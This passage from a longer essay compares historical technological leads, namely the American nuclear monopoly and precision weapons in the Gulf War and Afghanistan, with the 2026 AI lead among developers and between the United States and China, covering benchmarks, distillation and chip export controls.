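Sechser and Fuhrmann found that 51 per cent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, the issues that matter most to a target, compared with 72 per cent of other states' demands. This is evidence against the most obvious objection, that nuclear states may make more difficult demands.

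Matthew Kroenig reached the opposite conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the side with more weapons was more likely to win. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 per cent of the crises in the database he used contain no coercive threat, and that the database counts military victories as successful coercion. For example, it lists the Gulf War of 1991 as an American success, although Iraq had rejected the ultimatum. Their criticism is fair. Even without it, Kroenig's study would offer little evidence about 1945 to 1949, because it covers only crises in which both sides had the bomb.

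Kroenig defended his finding on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. In the exchange that followed, he argued that the list of threats must be faulty, because it implied that conventional strength didn't matter either. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that theories of bargaining predict this, since a strong state demands more and so does not necessarily get its way more often. Another contributor to the blog accepted their answer but thought they had missed an implication for their own result, that nuclear strength could also matter without raising success rates.

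Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, criticise both camps for counting cases in which nobody threatened to use a nuclear weapon. They find that only six of the fifty threats by nuclear states that Sechser and Fuhrmann studied included a threat to use nuclear weapons. Their own list has ten such threats since 1945, three of which plausibly succeeded: those against Japan in 1945, the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962, and China in 1969. With so few cases, a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent would fit the record. They leave out Berlin in 1948 because the American aim there was deterrence.

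Downes and Glaser think the result of a nuclear threat depends on whether the target expected it, and their published article, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), keeps this distinction. A state that enters a crisis knowing that its rival has the bomb has already decided that the issue is worth the risk, so the balance of weapons no longer predicts who will yield. A surprised target has not made that decision. Japan was surprised in August 1945. Stalin knew in 1948 that the United States had the bomb, and he blockaded Berlin anyway.

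None of these studies covers an American attempt to coerce the Soviet Union during the monopoly. The first American threat in Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists is against the Dominican Republic in 1961. The United States never sent Stalin an ultimatum, so the statistics can only suggest that one would probably have failed.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and put Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet police and prison camps, in charge. Beria had prisoners to build the plants and could take whatever he needed from an economy that was still short of food and housing.

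Soviet scientists had a good deal of help. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the type dropped on Nagasaki. The first Soviet bomb may have had a very similar design, according to the lecture group Lynceans, which puts its yield at about 22 kilotons. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Days after Nagasaki, the US Army also published an official account by the physicist Henry Smyth that described the methods that had worked for producing the explosive material, and the Soviets soon printed a Russian translation. German specialists made uranium metal for them at Elektrostal, near Moscow. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) adds that the Soviets had the "incalculable advantage" of knowing for certain that a bomb could work.

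The United States and Britain bought up the rich uranium ore outside their own territory and restricted sales of equipment to try to stop the Soviets. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, made a monopoly of raw materials central to his plan for lasting American supremacy, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nine*. Unlike the Brussels Act, which its signatories undermined, the uranium embargo mostly held. But the Soviets found ore in the Urals and elsewhere, and used it even when it contained only one or two per cent uranium, compared with 50 per cent or more in the best ore.

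American intelligence expected the shortage to last. In October 1946 the forerunner of the CIA's analytical branch forecast a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 its analysts doubted there would be one before 1953 and were almost certain there would be none before 1951. From July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Steury remarks that their projections had become more precise but less accurate.

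The analysts had evidence that should have corrected them. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had only one plausible use, extracting uranium metal, and this much was enough for about 60 tons of the metal a month. Shipping papers confirmed that some of it went to Elektrostal, and wartime aerial photographs confirmed the capacity of the works. But the analysts calculated from prewar geological surveys that the Soviets did not have the uranium for such a programme, and they trusted that estimate over the calcium evidence.

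The dates suggest that American experience gave the analysts a good timetable, although Steury concludes that it misled them. In June 1947 they assumed, as a worst case, that the Soviets had just reached the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942, when their first small reactor started. At American speed, the Soviets would then have a bomb in January 1950, which the report called "the absolute lower limit". The first Soviet reactor had actually started on 25 December 1946, and the bomb exploded 32 months later, almost exactly the time the Americans had taken. The worst-case date was only five months too late. The analysts mistakenly treated it as nearly impossible and added three years because they overestimated the Soviet shortage of uranium.

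American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the test in early September 1949, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. According to the History News Network, the announcement surprised the Soviets, who did not know that the Americans could detect it.

### Plans to exploit the window

Several people saw during the monopoly that it could not last, and proposed ways to use it while it did. The mildest idea was to trade it for a permanent system of control. In March 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, proposed that an international body own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make explosive material. They thought that inspectors alone could not be relied on to detect cheating, but that if a government seized one of the international body's plants, everyone would see it and have perhaps a year before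 that government could make bombs.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the United Nations that June. Violators would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviets proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing ones before any controls began. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent.

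Each side asked the other to take the risk first. Baruch's terms required the Soviets to open their country to inspectors and give up their own programme while the Americans still had bombs, and the Soviet terms required the Americans to give up their bombs in return for only a promise. Stalin had ordered his own bomb ten months earlier, so he probably would not have accepted any version that stopped him from getting it.

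Between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should demand that the Soviet Union accept international control and be ready to go to war if it refused. He expected Stalin to give way, but he accepted that the threat might have to be carried out. Russell later became a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament and for some years denied having held this view, before admitting it in a BBC interview in 1959. His reasoning could not account for the small size of the American stockpile, which was secret and held only nine bombs in 1946.

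Others wanted to attack without an ultimatum. Groves wrote in 1946 that a truly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly state's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became dangerous. The official board that evaluated the bomb tests at Bikini, in the Pacific, argued in 1947 that the United States must revise its definition of aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs passed the board's argument on to Truman with the relevant paragraphs marked, and noted that the decision was political. Gentile also quotes General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, who held that building a force to destroy America was itself an act of war, so destroying that force first was self-defence.

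Truman rejected preventive war. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs. In August 1950, a year after the monopoly ended, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, called for readiness to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the government disowned the speech. When Anderson recommended a preventive war in a newspaper interview later that year, the air force chief of staff removed him from his post.

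Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) shows that such ideas were much more common in and around the American government than historians had assumed. Officials knew that their nuclear advantage was losing value, and many thought they should use it before it was gone. But in 1949 and 1950 they believed the United States was too weak to risk a general war, and they avoided confrontation while they rearmed. They became bolder after 1951, when the arsenal had grown, so the advantage was most useful to them some years after the monopoly had ended.

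Trachtenberg's dates help to separate what the Americans could not do from what they would not do. Up to about 1948, a dozen or so unassembled bombs and thirty bombers might have burned several cities, but they could not have disarmed the Soviet Union or kept its army out of Paris. Analysts who doubted the Soviets had more than one small reactor would also have struggled to choose which plants to bomb. The monopoly in those years was not a decisive strategic advantage on Bostrom's definition, since the United States could not have ruled the Soviet Union with the weapons it had.

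In 1949 and 1950 both reasons applied. NSC 68, a review of American strategy that officials wrote for Truman in April 1950, said that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet leaders surrender and might leave them able to occupy most of Europe and Asia. It also said that Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable. The second reason alone might have been enough to rule out an attack, but Truman did not have to rely on it because the first also applied.

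The best evidence that the Americans would not start a preventive war comes from the next few years. By 1953 they had 1,169 bombs and the Soviets perhaps a tenth as many, with few aircraft able to reach the United States. President Eisenhower wondered privately that year whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. His government considered preventive war and formally ruled it out in 1954. This is not a clean test of restraint, because by then Soviet bombs could have destroyed London. The choice might also have looked more urgent in 1948 if the CIA had not been telling Truman that the Soviets would probably need another five years to build a bomb.

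The next American lead, in hydrogen bombs, was also short. The United States tested its first in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own device "a scant nine months" later, according to CIA historians quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The Soviet design was cruder, and the Soviets did not match the American one until November 1955. In the 1960s the Soviet Union acquired a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Some strategists now fear that AI could weaken such capabilities.

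## Precision weapons in Iraq and Afghanistan, 1991 to 2021

By the 1970s the Soviet Union had matched the United States in nuclear weapons and kept a much larger army in Europe. American planners tried to make up for the difference in numbers with better conventional weapons. They funded bombs that steer towards a laser spot, stealth aircraft that radar can hardly detect, thermal sights that show heat through darkness and dust, and satellites that soldiers use to find their position. The United States first used all of these together in 1991, against an Iraqi army that relied mostly on Soviet-designed tanks.

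### The Gulf War

Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition began bombing on the night of 16 January 1991, attacked on the ground on 24 February and stopped 100 hours later, having freed Kuwait. *Victory Misunderstood*, by the defence analyst Stephen Biddle (1996), puts the coalition's strength at 795,000 and its dead at 240, fewer than one soldier in 3,000. Israel's loss rate when it routed the Arab armies in 1967 was more than ten times higher. Every published forecast of coalition losses was at least three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

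Nobody knows how many Iraqis the coalition fought in 1991. The American command said 545,000. Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, cites two lower figures. An air force survey found no more than 336,000 when the bombing began, and a congressional report found about 183,000 when the ground war began. If the last figure is right, the coalition outnumbered the Iraqis by more than four to one. Mueller thinks that probably no more than a few thousand Iraqis died, whereas American intelligence at first guessed 100,000.

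The American lead was widest in the air. Stealth aircraft hit command posts in Baghdad on the first night of the 1991 war, and within days coalition pilots could fly almost unopposed above the reach of Iraqi guns, according to Frostic (1994), in *Air Campaign Against the Iraqi Army in the Kuwaiti Theater of Operations*, a study for the US Air Force. Crews then learned to find parked tanks with infrared sensors and destroy them one at a time with laser-guided bombs, a tactic they called "tank plinking". Meanwhile, two army corps secretly moved west and drove around the Iraqi defences through open desert. Mueller quotes the British commander as saying that without satellite receivers the troops would have struggled to navigate even by day. Iraqi units mostly stayed near roads for fear of getting lost.

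Some of the weapons did less than their makers claimed. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an audit for the US Congress, found that many of the claims were overstated, misleading or impossible to verify. The manufacturer of the F-117 stealth aircraft advertised 80 per cent direct hits, but the auditors' figures, as reported in The Independent, gave a scheduled mission a 41 to 60 per cent chance of a hit. Cloud, smoke, dust or humidity could defeat the sensors. For some kinds of target, GAO found, aircraft delivered an average of 44 tons of guided munitions, and many more tons of unguided ones, for each target destroyed.

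### Biddle's argument and the battle of 73 Easting

On the afternoon of 26 February an American cavalry regiment advancing through a sandstorm met a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, near a map line called 73 Easting. Captain H. R. McMaster's troop of nine M1 tanks and twelve lighter Bradley vehicles destroyed 37 T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about forty minutes. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles in the battle, and some 600 of their men were killed or wounded. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

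Biddle argued that the usual explanations could not account for such results. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them resisted. The Guard fired back and counterattacked after dark rather than giving up. Better tanks could not be the whole reason, because the US Marines, mostly in 1960s tanks without thermal sights, had fewer losses than the army. At the army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, a highly skilled home team playing the enemy with T-72s almost always beat visiting units with the best American equipment.

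In his view, the Iraqis made mistakes that American forces could exploit with their technology. They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles didn't stop shells, and on a flat desert they showed American gunners where to aim from thousands of metres away. Iraqi forward posts sent no warning of the attack. After weeks of bombing, tank crews had learned to run for shelter when they heard explosions, so many left their tanks just as the American tanks opened fire.

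Researchers had simulated the battle on a computer, vehicle by vehicle, which let Biddle compare what happened with what might have happened. The Americans had 68 armoured vehicles.

| Conditions in the simulation | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As in 1991, with both Iraqi mistakes | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning but stay behind sand piles | about 2 |
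| Iraqis dig in and get a warning | almost 50 |
| No thermal sights, both Iraqi mistakes | 16 |
| No thermal sights, Iraqis get a warning but stay behind sand piles | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy, both Iraqi mistakes | 40 |
| As in 1991, but the Americans advance strung out | more than 25 |

A tank in a proper pit stays out of sight until its own crew sees a target. The American thermal sights could see at least 1,600 metres further than Iraqi ones in the sandstorm, but they could not find tanks hidden this way, so the fight began at close range. Correcting only one mistake helped the Iraqis very little, because the other was enough to destroy them. When Biddle took away the thermal sights, a warning alone more than doubled American losses. Better technology had raised the skill a defender needed to survive. He concluded that new weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled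 armies but make much less difference when both sides are skilled.

The simulation covers one battle on flat ground. It also gave the Iraqis American-quality gunnery and maintenance in every run, so the Iraqis who made neither mistake were in effect Americans with Iraqi equipment. Iraq could not have trained such an army in the months before the war. Catching up is harder for a real trailing power than the simulation suggests, because half the necessary improvement brings almost no benefit.

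### Did air power win the war?

Those who credit air power say it had beaten the Iraqi army before ground troops moved. Frostic reports that bombing cut the fighting strength of 42 divisions by over a third in 38 days, and that perhaps half the troops deserted. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Measure of Airpower* (1998), Iraqi tanks left their positions only twice, and aircraft destroyed them both times. The analysts Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts wrote that the Iraqi units that survived to fight were irrelevant to the outcome.

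In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), Biddle answered that these supposedly helpless Iraqis had moved some 600 tanks into the path of the main American attack after the ground war began. He added that they had fought just as clumsily against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air. Mueller also finds that most deserters went home on leave before the bombing began and never came back, which makes the desertion figure weaker evidence of the bombing's effect.

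Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, used the record of the four-day ground campaign to test whether bombing had crippled the Iraqis' movement, command, supplies or morale, or destroyed enough of their equipment to decide the war. He concluded that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary", and gave more credit to the training and equipment of American and British ground troops. A blogger objected in *Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007) that losing forty per cent of its armour must hurt an already outclassed army, and that the front-line conscripts, whom aircraft had hit hardest, surrendered in large numbers. Biddle agrees that the conscripts hardly fought, but suspects they may never have wanted to.

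Press had also disagreed with Biddle, arguing that either American skill or American equipment would have been enough without the other. His example for skill was the Burqan oil field, where Marines with old equipment repelled an Iraqi counterattack without loss. His example for equipment was a battle at Wadi al-Batin, where M1 tanks won at short range. Biddle replied that defending, as the Marines did at Burqan, has always been easier than attacking. He pointed out that at least 76 T-72s at Wadi al-Batin hit American tanks no more than eleven times and still knocked out four, so better gunners would have done much more damage.

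Press and Biddle were partly answering different questions. Press explained why the coalition won so easily, and it probably had more advantages than it needed for that. Biddle explained why so few of its soldiers died, and his answer to that question is better because neither skill nor equipment alone had ever produced such low losses before.

Low losses also make a country with a technological lead more willing to use it. The historian Carter Malkasian, in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, describes how the Gulf War and the bombing of Serbia in 1999 persuaded Americans that they could achieve their aims largely through air power. The Gulf War still influences how people think about technological leads, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has used it as an analogy for a lead in AI.

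The 1991 victory gave the United States much less power over Iraq than over Iraq's army. RealClearHistory's *Gulf War 'Success' Bred American Hubris* (2022) calls the war's ending haphazard. Saddam Hussein crushed two uprisings and stayed in power through twelve years of sanctions. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded and took Baghdad in three weeks. Insurgents without tanks or aircraft then began burying old artillery shells beside the roads as bombs. By the time American troops left in December 2011, almost 4,500 of them and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians had died. The United States had replaced Iraq's government, but the new one was close to Iran, America's main enemy in the region.

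### Afghanistan, 2001 to 2021

The American lead in Afghanistan was even larger. The Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of the country and sheltered al-Qaeda, had a handful of old Soviet aircraft and could hardly threaten high-flying bombers. The Americans began bombing on 7 October 2001. A few hundred special forces soldiers and CIA officers, some on horseback, picked out targets for the aircraft, while Afghan enemies of the Taliban did most of the fighting on the ground. Kabul fell on 13 November and Kandahar, the Taliban's home city, in early December.

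The Americans' enemies adapted within months. In March 2002 al-Qaeda fighters in the Shah-i-Kot valley hid in caves and camouflaged positions, like the dug-in Iraqis in Biddle's simulations. American sensors had missed many of these positions, and the fighters killed seven Americans in a fight for one mountaintop. The Taliban later mostly stopped defending fixed positions against American troops, so guided bombs had few targets. Its fighters lived in villages, gathered for ambushes and then scattered.

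The Taliban's leaders rebuilt the movement from Pakistan. American drones killed some of its members there, but Pakistan was officially an ally and controlled the main supply route into Afghanistan, so the United States could not invade it. The Taliban's most effective weapon was a fertiliser bomb that cost a few hundred dollars at most, and the Americans responded with armoured trucks that cost several hundred thousand dollars each.

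The Taliban also had more at stake. They were fighting over who would rule their own country, whereas Afghanistan was one American commitment among several. When President Obama sent 30,000 more troops in December 2009, he announced that they would start coming home in July 2011. At the peak, the United States and its allies had more than 130,000 troops in Afghanistan, supporting a government that many Afghans considered corrupt. The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, remarks that a lack of military power was not why the United States failed to impose the government it wanted in either Afghanistan or Iraq.

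In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw. The Americans had trained the Afghan army to rely on air support and on foreign contractors to repair its aircraft. When the contractors left in 2021, the Afghans could not keep many of the aircraft flying. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, two weeks before the last American troops left. By common estimates the war had killed about 2,400 American service members, 66,000 Afghan soldiers and police, 46,000 civilians and 50,000 insurgents.

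The United States did achieve some of its aims in Afghanistan. It killed Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, in Pakistan in 2011, and al-Qaeda never repeated an attack on the scale of September 2001. Some American officers thought that a few thousand troops with air support could have kept the Taliban out of Kabul indefinitely. If they were right, the United States gave up a position it could have held, and so failed at the last step, using its lead. But holding that position would have meant paying every year to maintain a stalemate.

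### How rivals caught up

The Russians had foreseen much of this. When Eliot Cohen wrote *The Mystique of U.S. Air Power* (1994), they had been using the term "military-technical revolution" for more than a decade. But they lacked the money to act on the idea, and Russia reformed its army in earnest only after a clumsy war against Georgia in 2008. By 2015 it could hit targets in Syria with cruise missiles fired from ships in the Caspian Sea.

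China's leaders changed their military strategy in 1993 to prepare for high-tech local wars. They bought Russian fighters, destroyers and submarines, and developed missiles that could reach American bases and aircraft carriers. In 2016 they replaced seven army-dominated regions with five joint commands, and in 2020 they completed their own satellite navigation system. The American near-monopoly on guided warfare had lasted about 25 years. However, The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) argues that Chinese officers drew the wrong main lesson from 1991 by focusing on joint operations and neglecting how much better trained American troops were. China last fought a major war in 1979, so outsiders can only guess how skilled its forces are.

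Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 showed what can happen when skill does not keep up with equipment. Russia had far more aircraft and missiles, but its columns ran short of fuel on the way to Kyiv, and its pilots failed to destroy air defences that the Ukrainians had moved and hidden. Within six weeks Russia had withdrawn from the area around Kyiv.

Guided weapons then became cheap. Soldiers on both sides learned to steer small explosive drones into vehicles, trenches and individual men by watching the drone's video feed. Each drone costs roughly 500 dollars, and Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million of them in 2025. Russia built its own version of an Iranian long-range attack drone and launched about 800 drones in one night that September. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and attacked bombers at air bases, one of them in Siberia. Ukraine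 claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought it had hit about 20.

Neither Russia nor Ukraine kept an advantage for long. Russian jamming had cut the hit rate of one American satellite-guided shell to below ten per cent, according to a Ukrainian assessment that reached the press in 2024. Both armies jammed each other's drones and hung nets over roads. Russian units then began flying drones controlled through a thin glass-fibre cable, which jammers cannot affect, and Ukraine copied them. Weisiger concludes that no weapon survives long between well-armed opponents, so the rate at which a country can replace its losses limits what better technology can do for it. Neither side could easily keep drones from the other, because both bought many of the motors, cameras and batteries for them from Chinese companies.

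## The AI lead in 2026, between developers and between the United States and China

Like the armies in Ukraine, AI companies struggle to keep an advantage to themselves, because a rival can learn a lot from a model just by using it. A handful of companies make the frontier models, the most capable general AI systems at any time, and American companies have held first place since 2023. Estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to nine months, depending mostly on the test.

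### First place among developers

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and records which model has the highest. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed in first place for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. First place has since changed hands 17 times. The median model kept it for about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 kept it longest, for just over three months.

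Such a count gives narrow and wide leads the same weight. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place with 161 points to 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, as ProPakistani reported. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro was about 156 to 167, so it is unclear which model was better. The index also leaves out unreleased models, so a developer may be further ahead than its public models suggest.

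Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares models using the Arena leaderboard, where people see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. These votes give each model a rating like a chess player's, and a model rated *d* points above another should win a vote between them with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other, so voters would prefer the first to the fourth only about 53 times in 100. In early 2023 Google was 205 points behind OpenAI and would have lost about three votes in four, but by 2026 it was slightly ahead.

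Meta's rating hardly rose after early 2025, and the company fell behind other developers. But it had enough money to keep training models, and by September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ranked it third among developers.

### Open-weight and closed models

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run or modify it, whereas users can reach a closed model only through its developer. Researchers express the gap in months by finding how long ago a closed model first reached the best open model's score. By this measure, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about three months in October 2025, four in May 2026, and six to seven for hacking skills in October 2026.

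A lag in months can hide a large gap in ability if the frontier has just jumped. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 in a table by Epoch AI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. That eight-point gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

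Public benchmarks also overstate the abilities of open models, since developers can train on the questions or similar ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost half.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking, because the lag shows how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can use such skills without safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025 the lag was six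 to ten months.

AISI warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open models would soon match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. The longer lag that Epoch found in October may reflect those jumps, though it is based on different tests.

### The United States and China

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models overlaps with the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average.

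Arena ratings suggest a smaller lead. In March 2026 the top American model was 39 points ahead of the top Chinese one, which means voters would prefer the American answer about 56 times in 100. In May 2023, according to figures in Fortune (2026), the gap was over 300 points, which means they would have preferred the American answer about 85 times in 100. Stanford HAI expresses the 2026 lead as 2.7 per cent, but this percentage means little, because adding a thousand points to every rating would change it without changing how often voters would be predicted to prefer each model. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers may achieve high ratings partly by tailoring their models to Arena.

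In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a much larger gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated (CAISI, 2026). CAISI gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, chosen so that the difference between the two best predicts which models solve which tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 13 times higher. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

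The Arena and CAISI results are compatible. Most chatbot questions are probably easy enough for either model, so people vote based on style. CAISI's tests include long programming jobs that the weaker model often fails.

In July CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2 as well. The table lists the American model that each Chinese model roughly matched.

| Chinese model | Test | American equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
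| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US government, all subjects | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US government, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US government, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | British government, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, caused the most alarm. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking, and cost 40 per cent less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report on the subject "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

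A week after Kimi K3's release, the British and American institutes tested it together (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They gave it 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to exploit. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests. It had therefore come close to the best American models at the work most customers pay for, but was still far behind them at hacking, which has obvious military uses.

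America's lead in chips and money is far wider than its lead in model test scores. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, writes in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* (Council on Foreign Relations) puts the shares at 75 and 15 per cent in May 2025. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* cites Stanford's figures for private investment in AI in 2025, which were 285.9 billion dollars in the United States and 12.4 billion in China, but cautions that Chinese state funds complicate the comparison.

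Seven times the computing power has thus produced a lead of perhaps half a year. One reason the lead is not longer is that followers need much less computing power to catch up. By Epoch's estimates, OpenAI used 66 trillion trillion calculations to train GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 after training with about an eleventh as many. Epoch labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative, but even if it is off by a factor of two or three, Kimi K2.5 used far less.

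### How followers catch up

A follower does not have to repeat the leader's search. In September 2024 OpenAI's first o1 model showed that training a model to reason at length before answering worked well, much as the bombing of Hiroshima had shown Soviet physicists that a bomb could work. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for doing this and the weights of R1, a model trained with it, so any company could study the method or build on the weights. By February R1 was only five points behind o1 on Arena.

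Followers also copy closed models through distillation, training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect millions of answers from Claude. That April, the White House accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind in a memorandum quoted in the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's uneven results. That is plausible, because American companies block many hacking requests, so a copier would collect few good examples. Distillation is also unlikely to make a follower's model better than the one it copies.

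Researchers carry methods with them when they change jobs. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers at rival companies more than 100 million dollars each. Segal writes that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers while the United States attracts the most talented. That attraction may be weakening. Stanford estimates that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017 (The Next Web, 2026).

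Leading developers try to slow their followers down. They no longer publish their most important methods, they hide most of a model's intermediate reasoning from customers, and they sometimes restrict their best models to selected users. They also earn far more than their followers and spend the money on chips and researchers. The American government has also added a barrier.

### The controls on chips

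In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the fastest AI chips and the machines that make them. The rules defined the restricted chips by performance, so companies could design new ones that stayed within the limits. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, produced the H800, which calculated about as fast as the banned H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The government banned the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia then produced the much weaker H20. In December 2024 the administration extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it issued a rule limiting sales to most other countries, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May.

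Trump's administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and then asked for 15 per cent of the revenue. That December Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the far more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25 per cent. According to Kahl, the administration believed that "good enough" chips would earn money for American companies and keep China on American technology without endangering the American lead. But China's government had been discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia's chips in order to build up Chinese suppliers, and in August 2026 Nvidia's sales forecast still assumed no data-centre revenue from China.

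There is good evidence that the controls hurt China. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* describes China as severely short of computing power because of the controls, although the country has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, ten times as much as the United States. *America and China* argues that China would have almost every other advantage if it solved the shortage.

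Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three months while Washington was tightening its restrictions. DW reports that the restrictions pushed Chinese companies towards cheap open-weight models built on "good enough" technology, and that these models are now popular abroad.

The Asia Society's estimate of two or three months is much lower than CAISI's estimate of eight months from the same spring. The timing is also weaker evidence than it seems. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until late 2023, and companies can keep using chips they already own after a ban. Nobody knows how small the gap would be without the export controls. The controls have not stopped China from following closely, but they may well be one reason it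 has not taken the lead.

### Invention and adoption

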